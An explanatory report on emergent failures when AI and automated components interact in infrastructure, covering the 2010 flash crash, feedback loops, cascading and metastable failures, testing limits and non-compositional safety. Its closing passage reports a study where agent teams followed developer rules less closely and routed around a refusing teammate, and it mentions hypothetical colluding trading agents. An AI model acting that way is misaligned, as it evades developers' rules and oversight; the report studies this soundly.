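# Emergent behaviour of AI systems in deployed infrastructure

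## What the concern is and the terms it uses

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody designed any part to produce. Engineers have long applied the idea to bridges, road traffic and power networks. It now applies to artificial intelligence because AI components help run mobile networks, cloud services, power grids, vehicle fleets and supply chains. An AI component here means a learned model or AI agent that predicts, classifies, controls or makes changes inside a larger system. The concern is that every component can do its job correctly while the whole system does something harmful that nobody planned.

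### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In one well-documented case, on 6 May 2010, US stock prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The sequence of events below follows their account, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

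At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group used a program that set its sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed, and other buyers bought the first contracts. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained in the market, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

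The disruption was worse in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. Procter & Gamble was at one point down 36%. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, SEC official Berman (2010) described interviews with trading firms. The firms said that their systems had hit risk and position limits, that prices were moving so fast that they suspected bad data, and that they judged it prudent to trade less or stop. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost regained its earlier price, and the Dow Jones average closed just 3.2% down, according to SEC figures.

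The trading programs mostly followed simple rules. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column, Daly called the seller's program an "unsophisticated volume-driven algorithm". So the crash is evidence about automatic components interacting at high speed, but it does not show how learned components would have behaved.

It is good evidence, though, that the fastest programs in the market behaved during the crash much as they did on an ordinary day. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading second by second with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes just as they had before, while slower market makers changed their pattern. The high-frequency firms had never been willing to hold many contracts. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 net, against the 75,000 on offer.

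The seller's share of the blame is less settled. It sold about half its contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering, and Berman acknowledged that its individual sales did not match every price move. He said this was because the order changed how everyone else traded over several minutes. The data vendor Nanex argued that the seller's program never placed orders priced to trade immediately. Against this, Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were priced that way.

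### Feedback loops, tight coupling and herding

The crash illustrates several terms that recur in all the literature on the subject.

In a feedback loop, a component's actions change the measurements it acts on next. A thermostat's loop is useful because the heating warms the room, and the warmth then turns the heating off. The selling program's loop was dangerous. The program measured trading volume, but its own sales and the trading they provoked added to that volume, which allowed it to sell more. With no limit on price or time to slow it, Berman said, the order went through much faster than anyone might have expected, and ordinary buyers could not keep up.

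Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a problem in one spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. During the crash, traders who bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares spread the fall in prices from one market to the other within minutes. Tight coupling is one of the two conditions in the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

Herding means many components doing the same thing at the same time because they share a signal, a model or a rule. People do it too. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) describes how, after an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, reports of shortages at Heathrow airport sent drivers to petrol stations all at once. A thousand machines running copies of one model could also act all at once, without any panic.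 But acting at different times is not automatically safer. Berman attributed part of the trouble on 6 May to the firms' private trading pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways.

Feedback loops and tight links between components also help failures spread and last. In a cascading failure, each failed part shifts its load onto others, as when one power line trips and its neighbours overload. In a metastable failure, an overload keeps itself going after its first cause has gone. For example, customers' programs resend every request that a slow server fails to answer, which keeps the server slow. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) classes metastable failure as an emergent property, sustained by feedback loops that run across individually correct components.

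### Definitions and forms

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of an entire system that "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components" and that arises through their interaction. This is a working definition, and the study does not claim that it is universal.

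For computer systems, the usual starting point is the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul's paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), in which he sorts unwanted emergent behaviour into six forms.

- Thrashing: competition for a scarce resource uses the resource up. A computer with too many programs open spends its time moving data between memory and disk.
- Unwanted synchronisation: parts that normally act independently fall into step. Internet routers that exchange routine messages can drift into sending them all together and overload the network.
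- Unwanted oscillation: the system swings between states. Routing software moves traffic to the emptier of two links, fills it, and moves the traffic back.
- Deadlock: parts wait for one another in a circle. Two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle and each waits for the other to leave.
- Livelock: parts keep reacting to one another and get nowhere. Both robots back out, return and meet again.
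- Phase change: a small change in conditions tips the whole system into a different state. A network that copes with one level of traffic delivers almost nothing at a slightly higher one.

One form of emergent behaviour can lead to another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a case in which a coordinator clears a deadlock by reversing which robot waits for which. This creates a second deadlock, and clearing that one restores the first, so the system oscillates between the two. Protective rules can also have unintended effects. Mao, Govindan and colleagues studied route flap damping, a rule by which internet routers ignore routes that keep vanishing and reappearing. They found that a route that went down only once and came back could still be ignored for up to an hour.

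Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student responses to Mogul's paper, objected that software has an author with a view of the whole, so behaviour the author fails to predict is simply a bug. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, also thought such failures were probably "just unexpected", though he saw some use in treating them as a separate kind. Gomez seems right about a single program, but infrastructure mostly has no author who can see the whole design and find the bug in it. Carhart and colleagues, who wrote for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, point out that separate operators run energy, transport, water and communications, each towards its own local objectives.

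Read strictly, the Fraunhofer definition's phrase "cannot be deduced or explained" would wrongly exclude the flash crash, since investigators largely explained it. Carhart and colleagues set out a more modest category that fits infrastructure, weak emergence, for behaviour that people can understand and simulate but cannot reliably predict.

### Four things it is not

Emergent behaviour is most often confused with the failure of a single component. Carhart and colleagues argue that a broken cash machine is a component failure even when a long chain of events in other systems broke it. In the disruption to London's railways in December 2019, by contrast, every device followed its own procedure. The supply voltage fluctuated, and protective equipment disconnected the signals to prevent damage. The signals then had no power, because the backup supplies stayed off as long as the mains was working.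 The two are hard to tell apart because a storm or a snapped cable often starts the disruption, and only the later course of events depends on how the parts interact.

In a cyberattack somebody intends the harm, but the attacker may only start it. *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems* (Dabrowski and Mills, 2006) uses a simulated denial-of-service attack, which floods machines with requests, as its case study of emergent behaviour in large pools of shared computers. Nobody may have intended the way the rest of such a pool reacts to the flood.

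Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear in a model as its developers make it larger, such as arithmetic that smaller versions could not do. A tester can observe these abilities with no other system present. The two meanings are related when a new ability makes a new kind of interaction possible. For example, models that can negotiate with one another can run into problems that simple forecasting models cannot.

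Misalignment, an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended, is the hardest term to separate from emergent behaviour. In the flash crash of 6 May, the selling program followed its instruction exactly. But the fund presumably also wanted a reasonable price, which the instruction left out, so a critic could fairly call it a badly stated goal. One rough test is whether correcting a single component's goal would fix the problem. The flash crash is a borderline case by that test. A price limit on the order might well have prevented it, but the market would still have been thin, and firms would still have been ready to withdraw from it. Other cases are clearly emergent, such as the Fraunhofer study's scenario in which energy-trading agents come to collude without anyone telling them to.

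### How AI enters infrastructure

AI gets into these systems in four ways, and the risks differ.

An AI system can act as a controller, which is a device or program that measures another system and acts to keep it in a wanted state. One example is learned software that steers warehouse robots. Another is an xApp, a third-party program that controls part of a mobile network in near real time, often using machine learning. A controller is always part of a feedback loop, and two controllers that adjust the same equipment can work against each other without the makers of either one knowing that the other exists.

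It can also be a predictor or classifier inside a pipeline. For example, a model forecasts next week's demand and ordering software acts on the forecast, or a model labels web traffic as human or automated and a filter uses the label to decide what to block. The model only supplies input to another program, and if that program acts automatically, a person may have no chance to notice a problem. A loop can form here too, because the orders alter the sales records that the model uses for its next forecast.

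An AI agent is a system that takes several steps on its own towards a set task. It can change the infrastructure, for example by rewriting a configuration, restarting a service or deleting a database. Darius and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include people, organisations and even a heating controller. An agent in the narrower sense can change more than a controller, which adjusts only a few known settings. An agent with broad permissions can alter parts of the system that its operators never thought of as connected to the task.

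Finally, the data centres that train and run AI models are a large electrical load, and their demand can rise or fall abruptly. If many of them have the same protective settings and switch to backup supplies at the same dip in voltage, the grid loses a large block of demand at once. This is herding, but it does not depend on the models' outputs, because any other equipment with the same pattern of power use in those buildings would have the same effect.

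### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove that certain rules, combined in a certain way, will produce oscillation or deadlock. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) gives a theoretical treatment of deadlock and livelock as properties of a program's whole execution rather than of any single step. Such a proof applies to a real grid or network only if that system meets the proof's assumptions, which has to be established separately.

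Testbeds are small working copies of real systems, with real equipment or software. They are the best way to establish cause, because an experimenter can remove one component and run the test again. However, they may be too small to show behaviour that needs thousands of parts. Simulations can include that many, and an operator may keep a digital twin, a simulation fed with a real system's data, to try changes on first. A simulation shows that the behaviour follows from the model, so whether the result applies to the real system depends on how well the modeller has represented the parts and their links. Exploratory scenarios like those of Darius and colleagues support only the weaker claim that a chain of events is conceivable.

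Only incident reports can show that something happened in a deployed system. Many are postmortems, operators' written accounts of what caused an outage and how it unfolded. Incident reports depend on surviving records, which may be poor. Berman's colleagues needed three months to assemble the share-trading data for one afternoon, and then mostly analysed it minute by minute, although many of the firms traded in milliseconds. Carhart and colleagues warn that investigators, working in hindsight, look for a root cause and an orderly story, which makes the event look more foreseeable than it was. Some causes are also temporary states that leave no trace. In 2020, Carhart and colleagues found plenty of theory and many hypothetical models of infrastructure failure, but relatively few real cases that anyone had described as emergent.

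Surveys measure what experts or the public believe and how much they worry. They are the right evidence for whether the concern gets attention, but very weak evidence for how often such failures will occur.

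## Theory: how sound components produce unsafe system behaviour

Researchers in control engineering, road traffic, network physics and cloud computing have each described a way in which correct components can produce a faulty system. All four mechanisms can occur in systems that follow fixed rules, with no learned model. The small numbers used to explain each mechanism are illustrative unless a source is named.

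### Delayed responses to a shared signal

Suppose a power grid serves thousands of battery chargers that help balance it by drawing more power when supply exceeds demand and less when supply falls short. All of them read the same imbalance and act on it one time step later. For each megawatt of surplus, each charger draws an extra 100 watts.

A surplus of 10 MW now appears for a moment, and each charger responds by drawing 1 extra kilowatt. With 8,000 chargers that makes 8 MW. But the original surplus has already gone, so the grid is now 8 MW short. The chargers read the shortage and cut their draw to 6.4 MW below normal, which creates a new, smaller surplus. If x(t) is the imbalance at step t, the rule is

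x(t+1) = −g · x(t)

The gain g is the number of chargers times the effect of each, which is 8,000 × 0.0001 = 0.8 here and would be 1.2 with 12,000 chargers. The minus sign means that every correction overshoots zero.

| Step | Imbalance with 8,000 chargers (g = 0.8) | Imbalance with 12,000 chargers (g = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 MW | +10 MW |
| 1 | −8.0 MW | −12.0 MW |
| 2 | +6.4 MW | +14.4 MW |
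| 3 | −5.1 MW | −17.3 MW |
| 10 | +1.1 MW | +61.9 MW |

With exactly 10,000 chargers the swings would stay at 10 MW. The two columns differ only in the number of chargers. In practice the growth stops when the chargers reach their maximum power or protective equipment disconnects them, but by step 10 the imbalance is already six times the disturbance that started it. Carhart and colleagues make the general point that a component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another.

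*Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (Singhal, Ajjarapu and colleagues, 2017) derives the same kind of equation for solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Many inverters also adjust their output to hold the local voltage steady. This control is stable if, for every inverter, the strength of its response multiplied by the combined effect of all the inverters on its voltage stays below one. Each new inverter nearby adds to that combined effect, so an installer cannot show that a setting is safe by testing one inverter alone. Inverters must also respond less strongly on long rural lines to remain stable, and the limit on their response changes when the operator reconnects part of the network.

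Making every device respond weakly would avoid the oscillation but leave more of the surplus in place. If the 10 MW surplus lasts, the chargers reduce it only to 10/(1+g) MW, which is 5.6 MW at a gain of 0.8 and 8.3 MW at a gain of 0.2. Singhal and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated a small network. With weak settings, the voltage was stable but far from its target, and a small rise in the supply voltage pushed it over the legal limit. With strong settings, the standard control was always unstable, and a damped version worked only until a cloud passed over or a switch connected another part of the network, which made it oscillate.

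Prices can create the same feedback loop. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market that passes the wholesale price of electricity directly to consumers. A low price leads consumers to use more, which raises the next price, which leads them to use less. The market can become unstable once consumers respond to price more strongly than producers do. Storage and automatic demand response make consumers respond more strongly, so Roozbehani and colleagues expected such markets to become more volatile as these technologies spread.

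### Selfish route choice

Components can also cause harm when each chooses the best option for itself. The standard example is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968. A common version has 4,000 drivers, and *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) works through an equivalent one with 40.

The drivers can take either of two routes to the same destination. The first is a narrow road to point A, where the travel time in minutes is the number of drivers on the road divided by 100, followed by a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The second is a wide road to point B, which also always takes 45 minutes, followed by a narrow road that slows with traffic in the same way. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because one more driver would make the other route slightly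 slower.

The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it travels on both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody goes back. All the drivers are on the fastest route available to them, but their trips take 15 minutes longer than before the link opened.

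According to *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026), the paradox requires several possible routes, delays that grow with load, and route choices that ignore congestion in the network as a whole. Networks that carry data packets, delivery vans or computing jobs can all meet these conditions. Chen cites a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that when delay rises linearly with load, total delay under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible. For the 4,000 drivers, the ratio is about 1.24. No such fixed limit applies when delays rise sharply near capacity, as they do in many real queues.

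Removing routes can also help in AI infrastructure. Chen, who works at Harnets.AI, reports on a cluster of about a thousand AI chips that served a coding model. After engineers replaced its network with one that has a single fixed route between any two chips, throughput rose by 15%, and the wait for a response to start fell by about 41% for the slowest 1% of requests. Chen notes that this is not strictly Braess's paradox. The old network assigned routes by a fixed formula, so no component was selecting the best route for its own traffic, but the formula too ignored congestion.

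### Cascading failure

In a simple example, four power lines carry 300 MW into a town and share it equally, 75 MW each. Their limits are 90, 95, 120 and 160 MW. An automatic switch disconnects any line that exceeds its limit, before heat damages the line.

A tree touches the 90 MW line, and its switch disconnects it. The other three lines now carry 100 MW each, which is too much for the 95 MW line, so its switch opens too. The remaining two lines then carry 150 MW each, so the switch on the 120 MW line opens. The last line would have to carry all 300 MW, but its limit is 160 MW, so its switch opens as well. The town loses all its power although every switch has correctly protected its own line. If the town had needed 280 MW instead of 300 MW, the loss of the first line would have left 93.3 MW on each of the others, and no other switch would have opened.

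When a line fails on a real grid, electricity redistributes over all parallel paths at once. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away, as Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power network whose stations depend on communications for their control, and a communication network whose computers depend on electricity. In the model, each node of one network depends on one node of the other, and a node works only while it is connected to the main body of its own network. When some power nodes fail at random, their partners in the communication network fail too, which cuts other communication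 nodes off from the main body. Those nodes then stop working, their partners in the power network fail, and failures continue back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for networks with random links. A single network holds together as long as its nodes average more than one link each, whereas two dependent networks need an average of 2.4554. With an average of four links, a single network keeps a large connected group of nodes until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes, but the dependent pair collapses at 39%. The pair also collapses with less warning, since about 31% of all nodes still work just before that point and almost none do just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, contrasts this abrupt collapse with the continuous decline of an isolated network.

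Korkali and colleagues objected that the model includes the harm a connection can do but not the reason for having it. They simulated failures in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid, with realistic power flows and a control centre that used the communication network to spot and relieve overloads. More coupling made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could disable communication equipment. It made the grid weaker only in an extreme version, where the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and loads at the same place. Their model seems closer to real grids, where control systems usually have battery backup. So whether a link is dangerous depends on what happens at one end when the other end fails.

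### Metastable failure

Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, brought a range of stubborn cloud outages together under this name.

A hypothetical online service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It queues up to 5,000 requests, processes them in order of arrival, and rejects new ones when the queue is full. Customers' programs retry a request up to three times if the service rejects it or doesn't answer within two seconds.

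A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second normally receives 800, until a fault cuts its capacity to 300. If the fault lasts one second, 500 requests pile up. All are still answered within two seconds, and the spare capacity of 200 requests a second clears the backlog in two and a half seconds. If the fault lasts ten seconds, the queue fills with 5,000 requests and stays full after the fault ends. The service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but each answer now takes five seconds, and by then the customer's program has given up. The service cannot detect this, so it spends all its capacity on abandoned requests. Because every request fails, each is sent four times, which raises the load from 800 to 3,200 requests a second.

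The overload persists only because the service wastes work on late answers. If those answers counted, 1,000 useful answers a second would be more than enough for 800 customers, and the service would recover. To restore it, operators must cut new requests to below 250 a second, because four times 250 is the most the service can process. That means turning away more than two thirds of the normal traffic, all of which the service was handling minutes before.

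*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it copes only as long as no such overload occurs. In the example, the service is stable below 250 requests a second and vulnerable from 250 to 1,000. Operators choose the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. The paper describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Huang and colleagues also found that retries sustained more than half of the real outages of this kind that they studied.

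Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop, not the triggering event, as the root cause of such a failure, since many triggers lead to the same state. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) called this uncontroversial on his blog. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* traces the loop to components that disturb one another as each works to restore order. In its retry simulation, a server that can handle 35 requests per step receives 30. A mild surge caused only a passing disruption, but after a worse one the backlog grew without limit, even though it is reasonable for a client to retry and for a server to answer requests in order. In that model, serving original requests before retries can remove the failure without extra capacity. Feedback loops can also cause problems other than overload, as at a large gaming platform where one made the number of active servers oscillate.

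### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators did not expect and may not understand at the time. Sooner or later several small failures will combine, however good the management is. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He did not think extra safety devices would solve the problem, because they add complexity and may encourage people to run the system faster. For some technologies he suggested radical redesign or, failing that, abandonment.

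The four mechanisms support the part of Perrow's theory about tight coupling, since power shifts to other lines at once and retries follow within seconds. But they require much less complexity than the theory suggests. Four power lines are enough for a cascade, and one server with its clients is enough for a metastable failure. Complexity probably has more effect on whether anyone notices the danger beforehand.

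Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that complexity and tight coupling can produce accidents but do not make them inevitable. They studied US nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, all of which ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Staff in these high-reliability organisations report small errors promptly and treat them as symptoms of a wider problem. They train constantly, and in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank.

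It is hard to see what would settle the dispute. A long safe record does not refute Perrow, because an accident may still come, and the Berkeley group picked organisations that had already done well. Still, the Berkeley group's reply looks weaker for the infrastructure discussed here. An aircraft carrier has one chain of command, whereas twelve thousand battery chargers may have thousands of owners, and the chargers' oscillation could grow faster than any person could diagnose it. The Berkeley findings apply better to metastable failures, which often last for hours and so give staff who recognise the loop time to break it.

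### What learning adds

Learning can move a system across a threshold even if no one adds a device. Suppose each of the 8,000 chargers, which together have a safe gain of 0.8, learns from its own readings how strongly to respond. When a surplus lasts, a stronger response leaves a smaller error, so the chargers learn to respond more strongly. If each one raises its effect from 0.0001 to 0.00013, the gain reaches 1.04 and the swings begin to grow. Each charger has changed only slightly, and its own readings do not show that the others are making the same change. This follows from the equation and is not a finding about real chargers.

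Adaptation can also make a system safer. Singhal and colleagues designed an inverter control that adjusts its own settings as circumstances change, and they proved a condition under which it settles down. The settings change more slowly than the basic control acts, so the adaptation does not react to swings that are still dying out. *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022) reports simulations in which some inverters had unstable settings and adaptive control of inverters and batteries damped the resulting oscillations. In both cases the designers made stability an explicit aim of the adaptation, which it is not when a controller learns only to reduce its own error.

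Better learning does not remove Braess's paradox either. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* describes a small network of this type that carries six packets at a time. The best of the arrangements it considers sends three packets down each of two paths, with a delay of 83 per packet. A greedy method such as Q-routing, in which each router learns which neighbour offers the fastest delivery, will not stay with that arrangement, because another path is faster for the next packet. More accurate estimates would not change this. The routers would need an objective that counts the delay they impose on others.

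Shared models add a further danger because they can make errors coincide. Suppose 10,000 devices each misread the situation 1% of the time, and each misreading switches on 1 kW of load at the wrong moment. If the errors are independent, about 100 devices are wrong at any one time, and the number will very rarely exceed 130, so the unwanted load stays near 0.1 MW. If all the devices run the same model on the same input, they are all right 99% of the time and all wrong 1% of the time, when they switch on 10 MW at once. The average error is the same in both cases, and so is the error rate that a test of one device would measure. Real fleets will fall somewhere between these extremes because devices with the same model often receive different inputs.

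The four underlying mechanisms are the same as in older systems, and none of them depends on misalignment. For example, an AI agent that retries a failed task adds load to a struggling service, just as a simple script or any other client would. If the agent attempts a task four times, and the software beneath it attempts each request four times, one task can become 16 requests.

### Possibility and frequency

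The assumptions behind such a calculation can determine its result. Buldyrev et al. and Korkali et al. both modelled interdependent power and communication networks but reached opposite conclusions about whether more coupling is dangerous.

According to *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026), earlier work showed that the probability of Braess's paradox in a random network tends to one as the network grows. The paradox is therefore not confined to one contrived example. But planners do not lay out roads or cables at random, so the theorem does not show how often the paradox occurs in actual networks. Only studies of real route choice can show how drivers and routing programs behave.

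The retry arithmetic cannot predict how often metastable failures occur or what share of severe outages they cause. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, gives a rough judgement of their frequency. It calls them rare and says that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found that metastable failures nonetheless make up a substantial share of the most severe outages.

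## Theory: why the behaviour is hard to foresee

Engineers understand the mechanisms behind these failures well, but an operator who knows all of them may still be unable to tell whether a particular system will fail. The main reasons are that testing for rare failures takes too long, components can combine in too many ways, deploying a model changes the data it relies on, and safe components do not always make a safe system.

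### Testing time

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt). A tester who wants to be 99% confident that the rate is below r must run the system for so long that, if the rate were r, it would have only a 1% chance of getting through without failing. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.01 gives

t = ln(100) / r ≈ 4.6 / r

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free running needed |
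|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | about six months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | about 5 years |
| 1 in a million hours | about 525 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 525,000 years |

The argument goes back to two papers from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A tester would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will last another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of ten thousand more is therefore about 9%.

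A limit of one failure in a billion hours is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Much infrastructure can tolerate more frequent failures. If a fault is brief and local, it may be enough to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, which five years of operation can do. The argument matters for severe failures such as a national blackout, for which one in a million hours, or about one in 114 years, seems a reasonable target.

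Running many copies at once shortens the test. With 10,000 copies, Butler and Finelli's test time falls to 114 years. This works for a component but not for emergent behaviour. A maker can run 10,000 battery chargers on separate test benches for an hour and collect 10,000 charger-hours, but none of those hours are on a shared grid, where the dangerous swings occur.

Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard, if each test takes a tenth of a second. This might work for a model that forecasts daily orders, but not for a controller that acts ten times a second. Even for the forecasting model, the tester would have to simulate how suppliers and customers respond.

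Engineers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this yields smaller and smaller gains because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a good record for the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. The same presumably applies whenever an operator retrains a model.

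Another possibility is redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote on each decision. If each program is wrong once in a million times and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for every version. Butler and Finelli add that proving independence at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Voting would help even less among copies of one AI model, which tend to make the same errors.

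### Combinations of components

Suppose a mobile network operator can choose from 20 independently made control programs. They form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and just over a million combinations of all sizes. At one day per test, the pairs would take about six months, the groups of three another three years, and all the combinations nearly 2,900 years.

These numbers overstate the problem for a single operator, who runs one combination at a time and could test that one. But the combination keeps changing. If each of the 20 vendors releases an update once a month, the operator has a new combination every day and a half on average. A vendor may have only its own program to test and may not know which others its customers will install.

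Testing only the pairs would save time, but it can miss problems that involve three or more programs. Suppose three programs each draw up to 4 MW through a transformer with a limit of 10 MW. Any two draw at most 8 MW, so every pair passes, but all three together can draw 12 MW. Testing pairs could still find two programs that adjust the same setting in opposite directions, as xApps in a mobile network can.

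Designers can reduce the number of combinations that matter by separating programs, since those that share no equipment, signals or resources need little joint testing. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Designers of a new aircraft can meet these conditions more easily than infrastructure operators, who often connect systems that other people designed years earlier.

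### How deployment changes the data

Developers usually test a model on past data, but once people or machines act on its predictions, they change the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this "performative prediction" in a paper of that title.

Suppose evening electricity demand in a town is always 120 MW, and a model learns to predict it perfectly. The utility then connects the model to software that delays electric car charging. The software removes half a megawatt of demand for each megawatt by which the forecast exceeds 90 MW. On the first evening, the model forecasts 120 MW, the software removes 15 MW, and actual demand is 105 MW. The model made no errors in testing, but its forecast is now 15 MW too high because the utility used it to reduce demand.

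Retraining may solve this. If the model learns each day to predict the previous evening's demand, its forecasts go from 120 to 105, then 112.5, then 108.75, and settle at 110 MW, where they are correct again. But if the software removes 1.2 MW for each megawatt forecast above 90, the first forecast of 120 MW brings demand down to 84 MW. The next forecast is 84 MW, so the software removes nothing and demand returns to 120 MW. Demand alternates between the two levels indefinitely, and every forecast is wrong by 36 MW. As with the battery chargers, the cause is a delayed response that is too strong.

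Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the model has a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. They also showed that this stable model need not be the best available, even though it predicts accurately under the conditions it has created.

An engineer who knew how strongly the software would respond could have predicted the swings with a few lines of arithmetic. However, records from before deployment do not show this. A small trial may not reveal it either, because a few hundred cars barely change the town's total demand.

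Developers have more experience with data that change for reasons outside the model. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists three causes of a mismatch between training data and real use: gaps in the training data, differences between simulation and reality, and rare cases that become common. It does not list a model's effect on its own data. It also describes a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion at drone racing but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track.

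### Why safety does not compose

The three programs at the transformer all meet their specifications, yet together they can overload it. An easy solution is to divide the 10 MW among them in advance. A limit is harder to divide when the danger comes from a combination of different abilities. Suppose one AI agent is allowed to switch off a pump's pressure alarm for maintenance, and another is allowed to raise the pump's pressure. Together they can cause a dangerous pressure rise that nobody notices, though neither could do so alone.

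*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general version of this. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules about which capabilities jointly make others possible. To check a group of agents, a program starts with all their capabilities, adds any others the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The group is safe if the result contains no forbidden capability. Two agents can each pass this check alone but fail it together. A model in which each capability depends on only one other cannot represent this failure, because no single capability is enough to produce the forbidden one.

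Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks involved steps that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that joint dependencies are common in the software that agents use, but not that they are often dangerous. The check is fast, so the difficult part is writing a complete list of rules.

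Experiments suggest that safety can also fail to carry over from single AI agents to teams of them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 business and software tasks. On average, the teams achieved more of the business goal but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. In the consulting tasks, single agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams did, on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often. When one agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

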